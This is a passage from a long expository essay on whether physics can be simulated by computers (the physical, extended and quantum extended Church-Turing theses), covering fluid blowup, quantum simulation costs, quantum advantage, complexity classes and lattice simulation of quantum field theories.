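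Such a world is far from ours. By Newton's formulas, two stars as heavy as the Sun would have to orbit within about three kilometres of each other to reach the speed of light, but the Sun is 1.4 million kilometres across. Quantum theory removes the problem at small scales. The electric force between charged particles follows the same inverse-square law as gravity, but Pratt (2008), in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relatesto Physics*, notes that John Baez proved in 1983 that the quantum evolution of any number of such particles is computable.

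### Fluids that break down

The Navier-Stokes equations describe viscous fluids such as water, and the Euler equations describe fluids without viscosity. For about ninety years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could reach infinite speed in finite time. Mathematicians settled the question in 2026, with a great deal of help from AI.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) proves that a smooth external force can make a fluid that starts at rest reach infinite speed at one point in finite time, while its total kinetic energy stays bounded. Lei and Ren's *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) shortens the argument and shows that the force can be arbitrarily weak if the fluid is already moving. Some mathematicians had wanted an answer without any force, and Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the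 wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, called the force a controversial loophole.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved that the force is unnecessary. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that they computed an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. The paper's accompanying formalisation in the proof checker Lean takes the computed flow as given, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported on 21 November that the pair had not yet released the data for it. With Matei Coiculescu, Alpöge and Buckmaster also proved the corresponding result for the Euler equations.

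Breakdown does not by itself make a solution uncomputable. The equation dv/dt = v², starting from v = 1, has the solution 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. A pocket calculator can compute the solution at any earlier time, and at t = 1 there is no value to compute. Fluids are similar, because when a numerical flow is accurate enough, mathematicians can prove that a smooth exact solution lies nearby. A program can therefore try finer and finer grids until such a proof succeeds. It will succeed for any time before the breakdown, but for a later time the program runs for ever unless some other condition stops it.

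*A simple geometric construction of an ODE with undecidable blow-ups* (2024) describes an equation in finitely many variables for which no algorithm can decide from the starting point whether the solution becomes infinite. It leaves open whether the same is true for fluids. The known fluid computers don't settle this question, because they work by carrying a floating particle along a steady flow, and viscosity makes such a flow die away unless something drives it. *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (2020) calculates that, in a fluid of viscosity ν, a flow of initial strength M never carries the particle further than the same flow, at strength 1 and undamped, would in a time M/ν. The particle therefore completes only finitely many steps of a computation.

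A fluid would threaten the thesis more directly if it could speed up its own computation. Terence Tao suggested in 2016 that a fluid might break down by acting as a machine that builds a smaller, faster copy of itself, like the machines Davies imagined. If those copies could also run a program, they would complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. Nobody has shown that the fluid equations permit this. The flow Alpöge and Buckmaster found repeats one pattern as it shrinks, so it shows no sign of open-ended computing.

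After a breakdown, the equations may not determine what happens next. Lei and Ren cite a proof by Dallas Albritton, Elia Brué and Maria Colombo that a fluid at rest can evolve in more than one way under the same force, though that force is infinite at the starting moment. Where a theory gives no unique prediction, a simulator has no definite result to match, so the theory can't be used to test the thesis.

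In the flow that Lei and Ren analyse, the width of the core shrinks roughly as the square root of the product of the viscosity and the time remaining. In water, the core would be as narrow as a molecule about 10⁻¹³ seconds before the breakdown. The equations treat water as continuous, so they would already have failed by then.

### Whether Newtonian physics satisfies the thesis

Newton's laws don't specify what matter is made of, so whether the thesis holds depends on the assumptions added to them. It probably fails if we allow point masses, matter that can be divided without limit, or signals of unlimited speed. Davies's shrinking machines show this more simply than Smith's proof does. The thesis holds for finitely many bodies that stay apart, for waves if instruments have a finite size and response time, and for fluids until breakdown.

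The conditions that save the thesis come mostly from outside Newtonian physics. Atoms limit how finely matter can be divided, relativity limits how fast it can move, and in quantum theory a wave of limited energy can't have unlimited detail. Defenders of the thesis therefore can't derive it from Newton's laws and have to rely on the theories that replaced them.

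## What the thesis leaves open about speed

The physical thesis requires a program that always halts with an answer of the stated accuracy, but it sets no limit on how long the program may take. A program that needs 10³⁰ years to work out what a molecule does in the next second would satisfy the thesis. Paul Bernays noted this gap between principle and practice in 1935, when he observed that a number such as 67^(257^729) has no concrete meaning for anyone who actually has to calculate, as Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) recount in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*.

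### The extended thesis

According to the extended thesis, a classical computer, which makes no use of quantum effects, can simulate any physical process in polynomial time. The running time may grow with the number of particles, the length of the process and the accuracy required, but no faster than a fixed power of each. Most versions let the computer make random choices. Some versions cover only computers, rather than physical processes in general. For example, the physicist John Preskill uses the name "strong Church-Turing thesis" in *Simulating quantum field theory with a quantum computer* (2018) for the claim that a Turing machine can efficiently simulate any physically reasonable model of computation.

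The claim is stricter if accuracy means the number of correct digits. Braverman and Cook count a function of real numbers as computable in polynomial time only if a machine can find its value to within 2⁻ⁿ in a number of steps polynomial in n, so each extra digit must take little extra time. Chaos doesn't prevent this, because a program needs very little time to read the extra starting digits that the doubling map requires. However, Braverman and Cook list the motion of many planets and the flow of fluids among the problems that seem hard, meaning that nobody has an efficient method for them.

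In 1965, Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds independently proposed polynomial time as the criterion for a feasible calculation. Ladha and colleagues defend this criterion by pointing out that polynomial running times such as n¹⁰⁰ steps hardly ever come up in practice. Linear programming, the problem of getting the largest total out of limited resources, is typical. The first polynomial method took about n⁴ steps for n variables, and later ones reduced this to about n^2.38. They admit that this is a fact about the problems people happen to care about, and no theorem guarantees it for the simulation of nature.

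### Fifty particles

Quantum theory threatens the extended thesis because the obvious way to simulate a quantum system takes memory that grows exponentially with the number of particles. A system of 50 two-state particles has 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. A computer usually stores each amplitude in 16 bytes, so storing them all takes about 18 petabytes, the memory of roughly a million laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Each additional particle doubles the requirement, so 60 particles need about a billion laptops.

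Some states have much shorter descriptions. If the 50 particles are independent, 100 amplitudes describe them completely, and if they are only weakly correlated, a program can often compress the list a great deal. The full list is needed for highly entangled states, in which facts about small groups of particles do not determine how all of them behave together.

A program can avoid storing the list by adding up paths. Take the particle from the matrix argument, whose amplitudes change every second from u and d to 0.6u − 0.8d and 0.8u + 0.6d. To find the amplitude for going from up to up in three seconds, list every history that starts and ends at up:

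| History | Product of the factors | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| up, up, up, up | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.216 |
| up, up, down, up | 0.6 × 0.8 × (−0.8) | −0.384 |
| up, down, up, up | 0.8 × (−0.8) × 0.6 | −0.384 |
| up, down, down, up | 0.8 × 0.6 × (−0.8) | −0.384 |

The contributions add up to −0.936, which matches the result of the matrix multiplication. The program needs to store only the current history and the running total.

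For 50 particles that go through 32 rounds of interaction, a history consists of the state of every particle after each of the first 31 rounds, which is 1,550 bits, or less than 200 bytes. The whole calculation fits into a few kilobytes, whereas the full list took 18 petabytes. But the program has to go through all 2¹⁵⁵⁰ histories, about 4 × 10⁴⁶⁶.

A faster version splits the process in the middle. The amplitude for getting from one state to another in 32 rounds is a sum over all 2⁵⁰ states that the particles could be in after 16 rounds, and each term is a product of two amplitudes for 16 rounds. The program computes those the same way from amplitudes for eight rounds, and so on. Splitting cuts the number of steps to about 2²⁵⁵, or 6 × 10⁷⁶, and still needs very little memory, but both methods take exponential time.

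### Simulation as counting

A qubit is a two-state particle that a computer uses to store data, and a gate is an operation on a few qubits. Some simple sets of gates, whose matrix entries are all 0, 1 or ±1/√2, are sufficient for any quantum computation. With these gates, every history with a nonzero contribution contributes either +s or −s, where s is the same for all of them. The amplitude is therefore s(P − N), where P and N are the numbers of positive and negative histories, so anyone who could count histories quickly could simulate a quantum computer quickly. Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani knew this when they founded quantum complexity theory in the 1990s.

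Approximate counting isn't enough. If there are 1,000,000 positive histories and 999,000 negative ones, the difference is 1,000, but an error of one per cent in each count can add up to about 20 times that.

The link to counting became topical in October 2026, when AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as cⁿ for some number c above 1. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than cⁿ for every c above 1, and which also counts the solutions. OpenAI's model found a similar result at about the same time.

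*Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (Meichanetzidis, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2026) examines what this means for simulating quantum computers. Simulating a circuit with n qubits and G gates becomes a counting problem with about n + G variables, so the new algorithms are faster than tracking every amplitude only if G grows more slowly than n√(log n). For a million qubits, this allows fewer than about five gates per qubit, and Shor's factoring algorithm needs many more. Some quantum algorithms for 3-SAT did lose their advantage, because they still take exponential time.

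The new algorithms also have no practical use so far. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Still, the episode is a reason not to treat the hardness of counting as settled. Meichanetzidis and colleagues note that if somebody found a counting algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial, quantum computers could never be more than slightly faster than classical ones, and the extended thesis would nearly be true.

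### Evidence that quantum computers are faster

Preskill called the strong thesis "probably wrong", partly because physicists have tried for decades to simulate quantum systems efficiently on classical computers without success. Factoring gives a more specific reason to doubt the thesis.

Peter Shor discovered in 1994 that a quantum computer can find the prime factors of a whole number in polynomial time. To factor 21, for example, one can divide successive powers of 2 by 21 and keep the remainders: 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, and then the same again. The pattern repeats every six steps, so 2⁶ − 1 is a multiple of 21. It equals (2³ − 1)(2³ + 1), or 7 × 9, and the factors that 7 and 9 share with 21 are 7 and 3. This works for most choices of the starting number. For a 600-digit number, however, the number of steps before the pattern repeats may itself have hundreds of digits. A quantum computer computes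 the remainders for all the exponents in superposition, then applies an operation that makes the contributions to most results cancel. The remaining results give the length of the pattern.

For a number with n binary digits, a practical version of the algorithm uses about n³ gates, up to a constant factor. That is about 9 billion for n = 2,048. The best published classical method takes time that grows roughly exponentially in the cube root of n, and the usual formula gives about 10³⁵ steps for n = 2,048. But nobody has proved that a fast classical method doesn't exist.

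Experimenters have looked for tasks on which existing quantum computers already outperform classical ones. The standard task is random circuit sampling, in which the machine runs a circuit of randomly chosen gates many times and measures every qubit after each run. Theorists have shown, under reasonable assumptions, that no classical computer can sample efficiently from the resulting distribution. In 2019 Google drew a million samples from a 53-qubit circuit in 200 seconds and estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years. By 2022 Feng Pan and colleagues had done the task in about 15 hours with 512 graphics processors.

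Later experiments show a wider gap between quantum running times and estimated classical ones. In March 2025 a team at the University of Science and Technology of China reported that its Zuchongzhi 3.0 machine had collected a million samples from a circuit with 83 qubits and 32 layers of gates in a few hundred seconds. The team estimated that Frontier, then one of the fastest supercomputers, would need 6.4 billion years for the same task. The experience of 2019 suggests that such estimates reflect the best classical method known at the time and can drop sharply as methods improve.

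Samples are also hard to check, because checking them requires the same infeasible calculation. In October 2025 Google reported an experiment without this weakness. Its Willow chip ran a circuit on 65 qubits forwards, disturbed one qubit, and ran the circuit backwards to measure how far the disturbance had spread. The result is a single number, which another quantum computer could confirm. Google said the experiment took 2.1 hours on the chip and would take 3.2 years on Frontier.

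No experiment of a fixed size can refute a claim about growth rates, and noise weakens the evidence further. Dorit Aharonov and colleagues proved in 2022 that if every gate has a fixed chance of error, a classical algorithm can imitate random circuit sampling in polynomial time, although their algorithm is too slow to use. A quantum computer must therefore correct its errors as it runs to beat classical computers at every size. Google showed in 2024 that its error correction improved as it used more qubits for each unit of data, which is what large machines require. In my judgement the extended thesis is very probably false, and the case against it rests more on Shor's algorithm and error correction than on the sampling records.

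### What nobody has proved

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a classical computer can solve in polynomial time, and BQP is the class that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. BQP contains P because a quantum computer can run classical programs. A classical computer can evaluate the sum over paths using only polynomial memory, so BQP lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems that a classical computer can solve with polynomial memory and no limit on time.

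BQP contains P and is contained in PSPACE, so if P equaled PSPACE, BQP would equal P, and classical computers could efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can. A proof that BQP is larger than P would therefore also prove that P differs from PSPACE, which theorists have been unable to do since the 1970s. This is why the evidence against the extended thesis consists of algorithms, experiments and failed attempts to find fast classical algorithms, but no proof.

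The better-known problem of this kind is P versus NP, where NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. It was still open on 3 December 2026, when the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity). PSPACE contains NP, so a proof that P differs from NP would also show that P differs from PSPACE, but not that quantum computers are faster than classical ones.

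AI systems have been quickly solving problems related to P versus NP. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP differs from VNP, an analogue of P versus NP for calculations made of additions and multiplications. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised his confidence that P differs from NP from 95 to 96 per cent, and said that nobody knows when a proof might come. Fortnow doesn't expect one in his lifetime "by man or machine", and had written in *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's results of early October brought P versus NP no closer to a solution. Given the year's results, it seems rash to be confident about what machines will not prove.

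### Quantum speedups on random inputs

Theorists can prove more if they count only how many entries an algorithm reads from its input, a long table of bits. A quantum algorithm can read entries in superposition. Shor's algorithm relies on a lookup problem in which the table is certain to contain a repeating pattern and the task is to find the pattern's length. Theorists have proved that a quantum algorithm can solve this problem with exponentially fewer reads than any classical algorithm.

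Very few tables have a repeating pattern. Among 1,000-bit tables, the fraction that repeat every 100 bits is 2⁻⁹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁷¹. On tables with no pattern, the best quantum methods that theorists knew gave much smaller speedups. Lov Grover's algorithm finds a marked entry among a trillion with fewer than a million lookups, roughly the square root of the classical number, and Bennett and colleagues proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better.

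Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that this holds quite generally, so that large speedups on yes-or-no problems need some rare structure in the input. Turturean (2026) proved it in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, using a research system at the company Physical Superintelligence that ran a non-public Anthropic model, and the proof checker Lean confirmed the main theorem. Suppose that a quantum algorithm makes T lookups. A classical algorithm can then estimate the probability that it answers "yes" to within ε, on all but a fraction δ of tables, with at most

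(4T)⁸ / (ε¹⁴ δ⁸)

lookups. For ten quantum lookups and ε and δ of one tenth, the bound is 7 × 10³⁴, so it is no use in practice. But it is polynomial in T.

The proof uses the polynomial p that gives the probability of "yes" as a function of the table's bits. If the algorithm makes T lookups, p has degree at most 2T. For example, a quantum algorithm can tell with one lookup whether two bits x₁ and x₂ differ, and its polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which has degree 2. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in p when that bit flips. Here both bits have influence 1, the largest possible value, because flipping either one always changes the answer.

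The average of a million bits, by comparison, is a polynomial of degree 1 in which each bit has an influence of only 10⁻¹². But for a random table the average is almost always within a few thousandths of one half, so a classical algorithm can answer "one half" without reading any bits. Turturean's theorem is that every low-degree p either varies little from table to table or has a bit with appreciable influence. To imitate the quantum algorithm, the classical one reads the most influential bit, puts its value into p, and repeats until what remains of p is nearly constant.

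The extended thesis remains in doubt despite the theorem. Aaronson (2026) points out in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the theorem has no effect on Shor's algorithm, whose table has a pattern, or on the simulation of physics and chemistry, which generally doesn't involve such tables. It also covers only yes-or-no problems. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, cite a search problem by Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry in which the table is random and a quantum algorithm still needs exponentially fewer lookups than a classical one.

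Counting lookups can also mislead, because a result about algorithms with access to a table may not hold for ordinary algorithms. Fortnow reports a recent proof that with a suitable table, BQP contains problems outside a class called IP, even though BQP lies entirely within IP when there is no table.

### The quantum extended thesis

The quantum extended thesis is the claim that a quantum computer can simulate any physical process in polynomial time. It is close to Nielsen's version of Deutsch's principle. In Preskill's wording, the quantum computers that engineers plan to build in the coming decades will be able to efficiently simulate any process that occurs in nature.

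The main argument for it is that known interactions are local, so a quantum computer can simulate them a few particles at a time. Suppose that n particles stand in a row and each interacts only with its neighbours, with strength 1 in suitable units. The quantum computer represents each particle by a qubit. It divides the total time t into r short intervals, and in each interval it applies one gate to every neighbouring pair. This introduces a small error, because the real interactions act simultaneously. If the computer applies the gates to every other pair first and then to the rest, the error in each interval is at most n(t/r)², so the total error is at most nt²/r.

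To simulate 50 particles for a time of 10 with a total error of one hundredth, 500,000 intervals are enough, which requires about 25 million gates. Doubling the number of particles to 100 multiplies the number of gates by about four, while a classical computer that stores every amplitude would need 2⁵⁰ times as much memory. Seth Lloyd showed in 1996 that the method works for local interactions in general, and researchers have since found faster methods.

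The mathematician Michael Freedman suggested in 1998 that a computer based on a topological field theory, in which only the overall shape of particles' paths matters, might solve problems that ordinary quantum computers can't solve efficiently. Lloyd's method doesn't apply to these theories because they don't describe a collection of separate particles. But in 2002 Freedman, Alexei Kitaev and Zhenghan Wang proved that a quantum computer can simulate such theories efficiently, which supports the claim.

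Nobody has derived the quantum extended thesis from the laws of physics. Other field theories need separate arguments, and gravity may be an exception. Preskill wrote that if the thesis is false, "that's even more exciting", because nature would contain computing power that quantum computers lack.

The quantum extended thesis implies the physical thesis. The matrix argument shows that a Turing machine can simulate any quantum computer, so given enough time it can also simulate any process that a quantum computer can simulate in polynomial time.

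### Soap films and hard problems

The theses about speed also apply to proposals to solve hard problems by physical means. Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes only 44,850 comparisons, but nobody knows a significantly faster way to find one than trying all the groups. The problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

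Soap films have been proposed as a fast way to solve another hard problem, joining a set of points by the shortest possible network. When two parallel glass plates with pegs fixed between them are dipped in soapy water, a film forms that connects the pegs. Surface tension shrinks the film's area, and so the length of the network. Aaronson tried the experiment for a 2005 article on such proposals and found that the film did not always settle into the shortest network.

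For example, suppose four pegs stand at the corners of a rectangle five centimetres wide and four high. One possible network has a horizontal piece in the middle, with two branches at each end, and is 11.9 centimetres long. Another has a vertical piece in the middle and is 12.7 centimetres long. Any small change to either network makes it longer, so a film that forms the longer one will stay in that shape. The number of networks that can hold a film in this way can grow exponentially with the number of pegs.

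A computer can simulate the shrinking of the film without finding the shortest network, because the film may not settle into it either. In 1985, Wolfram drew a more general conclusion from his version of the thesis: if a computer needs exponentially many steps to find the lowest-energy state of a system of particles, the system itself must take exponentially long to reach that state. Glass, for example, cools into a disordered arrangement and can stay that way for centuries, although a crystal would have less energy.

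Aaronson suggested treating the impossibility of solving NP-complete problems efficiently as a physical principle. Violating it could count against a proposed theory, much as violating the second law of thermodynamics would. For example, Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd showed in 1998 that if the Schrödinger equation were slightly nonlinear, a quantum computer could solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. The principle is a reasonable guide, but it has a weaker basis than the second law. Nobody has proved that NP-complete problems are hard for classical computers, though most researchers expect them to be hard even for quantum ones.

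### Processes without a shortcut

An efficient simulation may still take longer than the process it simulates. Some processes do have shortcuts. An astronomer who knows the period of a planet in a circular orbit can find where it will be in a million years with one division, without computing the positions in between. Even a chaotic process may have a shortcut. If the doubling map starts from a fraction a/q, its value after k steps is (2ᵏa mod q)/q. A computer can find this value for a billion steps in about 60 multiplications by repeated squaring.

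Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if no method finds its outcome much faster than going through its steps. He expected that many physical processes are irreducible and that no device could provide a shortcut, because every device is a physical system with no more computing power than a universal computer.

Part of this has been proved for programs in general. Suppose a program A could determine, in only about √t steps, what any program outputs within t steps. As in the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, one could then write a program B that uses A to predict what B itself outputs within a trillion steps, and then outputs something else. B would finish after little more than a million steps, well within the trillion, so A's prediction would be wrong, which means A can't exist.

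The result also applies to physical systems that can run any program, such as Moore's mirrors. No single method can predict the particle's position from every starting point much faster than following it round by round. But the theorem only rules out a shortcut that works for all programs or all starting points. A particular process might still have an undiscovered shortcut, as the motion of the planets did before Kepler, and nobody has proved that the weather, for instance, is irreducible.

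### Which thesis guarantees what

The extended thesis implies the quantum extended thesis, because a quantum computer can run any classical program. Both imply the physical thesis. None of the claims in the table guarantees a shortcut, a fast solution to NP-complete problems, or an answer to every question about a system's whole future.

| Thesis | What it guarantees | Limit on running time | What would refute it |
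|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | A Turing machine can compute every function that a physical computing device computes | None | A working hypercomputer |
| Physical | A Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any stated accuracy | None | A finite system whose behaviour no program can approximate |
| Extended | A classical computer can do the same efficiently | Polynomial | Large, reliable quantum computers, if some problem in BQP is hard for classical ones |
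| Quantum extended | A quantum computer can do the same efficiently | Polynomial on a quantum computer, possibly exponential on a classical one | A process that no quantum computer can simulate in polynomial time |

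## Simulating a quantum field theory

Nobody has yet derived the physical thesis from the laws of physics. Nielsen posed this as an open problem in *Interesting problems* in 2004 and returned to it in 2015. The problem is to prove that a universal computer can simulate every process that physicists' best theories allow. Nielsen pointed out that the question makes sense for quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrically charged particles, but not for quantum mechanics alone, which is a framework for building theories and doesn't specify what particles or forces exist. For quantum electrodynamics, the task is to design a computer that obeys the theory's laws and can simulate any other system that obeys them.

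Quantum electrodynamics and the Standard Model are quantum field theories. A field has an infinite list of amplitudes, so the matrix argument doesn't apply to it until somebody shows how to truncate the list with a calculable error.

### Two infinities

A field has a value at every point in space, as temperature does in a room. The state of a quantum field assigns an amplitude to every possible pattern of values. The vacuum is the state with the lowest energy, and particles are disturbances of it.

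The list is infinite for two reasons. Any region, however small, contains infinitely many points, and at each point the field can take any value, however large. Physicists remove the first infinity by lattice regularisation, which replaces space by a grid of points a distance a apart. The standard example is φ⁴ ("phi-to-the-fourth") theory, whose field has one number φ at each point. In d space dimensions, its energy on the grid is the sum over all points of

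a^d × [½π² + ½(∇φ)² + ½m₀²φ² + (λ₀/24)φ⁴].

Here π measures how fast the field is changing, and ∇φ is the difference between neighbouring points divided by a. m₀ helps set the mass of the particles, and λ₀ sets how strongly they interact. If λ₀ is zero, they pass straight through one another. The Higgs field of the Standard Model has the same kind of self-interaction, though it has four numbers at each point.

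The second infinity remains even with the grid, because the field at a single grid point behaves like a particle on a line with position φ, and the state of such a particle has infinitely many amplitudes.

### What a simulation has to deliver

Suppose a user wants to know what happens when two particles collide. The user supplies the momenta of the particles, the duration of the experiment and the permitted error. The program has to sample from the possible results, or calculate their probabilities, within that error. To do so it must choose three cutoffs:

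- a grid spacing, which should be small compared with ħc/E for a process of energy E (about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁰ metres for a collision at 13 trillion electronvolts, close to the highest energy of the Large Hadron Collider);
- a largest field value and a smallest step between values;
- a size for the simulated region, since the particles need room to approach and separate.

For the physical thesis, a machine must be able to calculate how large an error each cutoff causes.

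The error bound has to cover the whole distribution of results. Jordan, Lee and Preskill's *Quantum Algorithms for Quantum Field Theories* (2011) gave the first detailed algorithm for simulating particle collisions, but required only that the probability of each outcome be right to within ε. Aaronson, in a blog post of the same title, asked whether the distribution as a whole would be accurate too. Small errors in the individual probabilities can add up to a large error in the distribution. Suppose a collision has a million equally likely outcomes, and a faulty program never produces half of them and produces the rest twice as often as it should. Each probability is wrong by only one in a million, but half of all real collisions have a result that the program never gives.

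### How energy limits the field

A large field value requires a lot of energy, so a system with limited energy rarely has one. In *Quantum Computation of Scattering in Scalar Quantum Field Theories*, a longer account of the algorithm, Jordan, Lee and Preskill (2011) used this to prove that finitely many field values are enough to describe the state. If the total energy is at most E and m₀² is positive, the average of φ² at any grid point is at most 2E/(a^d m₀²), because no other term in the energy can be negative. The probability that φ exceeds Φ is then at most that average divided by Φ².

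Consider a row of 1,000 grid points, with a and m₀ both equal to 1 and an energy of at most 2,000. (The vacuum alone has an energy of about 840 in these units if λ₀ is zero.) The average of φ² at each point is at most 4,000. The chance that φ at a given point exceeds a cutoff of 20,000 in size is therefore at most one in 100,000, and the chance that this happens at any of the points is at most one in a hundred. The same reasoning applied to π gives a step of about 0.00016 between values of φ. Each point then needs about 250 million values, which fit into 28 qubits. Ten times the accuracy requires only three or four more qubits per point.

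This proves that a finite list can describe the state well at any one moment. A program that evolves the list must also control the error at the cutoff, which arises because amplitude that should move to higher values cannot do so.

### When the energy has no limit

In *Energy, Bosons and Computational Complexity* (2026), Rudolph, Motamedi and colleagues studied this error for computers that use modes of light. A mode can hold any number of photons and is mathematically the same kind of system as a field at one grid point. They use "energy" to mean the average number of photons.

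Suppose a program keeps only the states with up to N photons. The error depends on the probability of more than N photons and on how strongly the interaction couples the states the program keeps to those it drops. For an interaction of degree four, like φ⁴, this coupling grows roughly as N². If the sixth power of the photon number has a finite average, the probability of more than N photons falls fast enough to offset that growth, and the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/N.

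If the program isn't given that average, it can't compute N in advance. It can instead start with a trial cutoff, evolve the state in short steps, and estimate how much of the state it discards after each step. If the total is too large, it raises the cutoff and starts again. Rudolph and colleagues proved that this search always ends if the averages of all powers of the photon number stay finite throughout the computation. A Turing machine can therefore simulate any such computation without being given a bound on its energy.

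The condition can fail, even for simple interactions. Squeezing, a standard operation on light, creates photons in pairs. Squeezing an empty mode by an amount r produces an average of sinh²(r) photons, which is roughly e^(2r)/4 for large r. Suppose an interaction squeezes the first mode by r = t x⁴, where t is the elapsed time and x is the position variable of a second mode. If the second mode also starts empty, the probability density of x is proportional to e^(−x²). At t = 0.01, the density at x = 10 is only 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, but squeezing by the corresponding amount produces an average of 2 × 10⁸⁶ photons. Larger values of x contribute even more, so the overall average is infinite at every moment after the start.

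An infinite average doesn't make the results uncomputable. In this example, the chance that x lies outside the range from −10 to 10 is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵. A program can ignore those values and still calculate the probability of each photon count to more than 40 decimal places. Rudolph and colleagues have conjectured, but not proved, that a Turing machine can simulate such computers in general, even when their energy is infinite.

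They did prove that some questions about these systems are undecidable, including whether the energy ever becomes infinite. Their proof starts from a Diophantine equation and uses one mode for each unknown. These modes start with one photon each on average, so every combination of whole numbers has some amplitude. The squeezing of a further mode can build up only if the equation has a solution. That mode's average photon number is at most 1/3 if there is no solution, and infinite if there is one.

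Measuring that average would not let an experimenter solve the halting problem, because the number of runs needed depends on the size of the smallest solution, and in general no computable rule gives an upper limit on that size. If the only solution is 20, for example, the chance of finding 20 photons in the relevant mode is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the experimenter would need billions of billions of runs to notice it.

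Energy also affects how fast these computers can solve problems. If it grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time any problem that they can. The proof assumes that a program can efficiently calculate how each gate acts on states of limited energy, which is true of the gates that experimenters commonly discuss. With exponential energy and suitable gates, a fixed number of modes is enough to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. This isn't practical, since 2²⁰⁰ photons of visible light carry about as much energy as the Sun emits in 50 million years.

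### Kieu's hypercomputer

These results help in judging Tien Kieu's 2003 claim that his proposed quantum hypercomputer could solve Hilbert's tenth problem, the undecidable question of which Diophantine equations have solutions.

Kieu's device also has one mode for each unknown. The energy of a state is the square of the equation's polynomial, evaluated at the state's photon numbers. For the equation x² − 49 = 0, a state with n photons has energy (n² − 49)², so the ground state has seven photons. If the equation has no solution, the lowest energy is above zero. To reach the ground state, the device starts with an interaction whose ground state is easy to prepare and slowly changes it into the required interaction. According to the adiabatic theorem, a system that starts in its ground state stays close to the ground state as it changes, if the change is slow enough. An experimenter then counts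 the photons and checks whether the numbers solve the equation.

How slow the change must be depends on the energy gap between the ground state and the next level throughout the process. Rudolph and colleagues note that there seems to be no rigorous proof of a gap for Kieu's device, and that the device may need infinite time. Warren Smith published counterexamples to a crucial step of Kieu's argument in 2006, and Kieu has defended the argument.

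The claim faces a more general difficulty. Suppose a computable rule gave a long enough running time for every equation, and all the averages of the photon numbers stayed finite. A Turing machine should then be able to simulate the run by raising its cutoff as described above, and so solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which no Turing machine can do. Kieu's device must therefore need either unlimited energy or a running time that nobody can calculate in advance. In the second case, an experimenter who had found no solution would never know whether the device had run long enough.

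A restricted version of the idea works in theory. The proof that exponential energy is enough for NP uses a similar slow change to solve equations whose solutions have a known maximum size, and it rigorously bounds the gap. A Turing machine can also do this search because it is finite, so the device's only advantage is speed.

### Scattering particles on a grid

The grid is harder to justify than the field cutoff, because a quantum field theory doesn't simply converge as the grid gets finer. Interactions shift the mass of the particles, and the size of the shift depends on the spacing. In three space dimensions, a first approximation to the mass m that an experimenter would measure is

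m² = m₀² + 0.114 λ₀/a².

Suppose λ₀ is 0.1 and the measured mass should be 1. The program has to set m₀² to about −113 for a grid spacing of 0.01, and to about −11,400 for a spacing of 0.001. This readjustment is called renormalisation. If the program kept m₀ fixed, the measured mass would grow without limit as the grid became finer.

Kenneth Wilson explained around 1970 why the method works. Short-distance details affect long-distance behavior almost entirely through a few numbers, such as the mass and the interaction strength. Preskill explains that once a program has set those numbers correctly, very different short-distance models give the same long-distance predictions. He therefore calls the infinitely many variables in each region "a convenient fiction".

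The algorithm for φ⁴ theory simulates a collision in five steps.

1. *Prepare the vacuum without interactions.* With λ₀ at zero, the amplitudes follow a many-variable bell curve, for which there is a known method.
2. *Create the incoming particles.* The operation that adds a localised particle to the vacuum isn't unitary, so the computer uses one extra qubit. It simulates an interaction that couples "vacuum, qubit 0" to "one particle, qubit 1". The state then moves from the first to the second just as a coupled spin moves from up to down, and the computer stops when the change is complete.
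3. *Switch on the interaction slowly.* Creating an unwanted particle costs energy because the particles have mass, so a slow enough change rarely creates one. Left alone, the particles would drift and spread during this step. The computer prevents this by interrupting the process many times to run the motion backwards for a short while.
4. *Let the particles collide.* The energy is a sum of terms that depend on φ and terms that depend on π. The computer alternates between the two in short intervals, and converts the state at each grid point from one description to the other in between.
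5. *Measure the result.* The computer slowly switches the interaction off and counts the particles with each momentum. If some of the outgoing particles may have stuck together, it instead measures the energy in small regions, much as a detector does.

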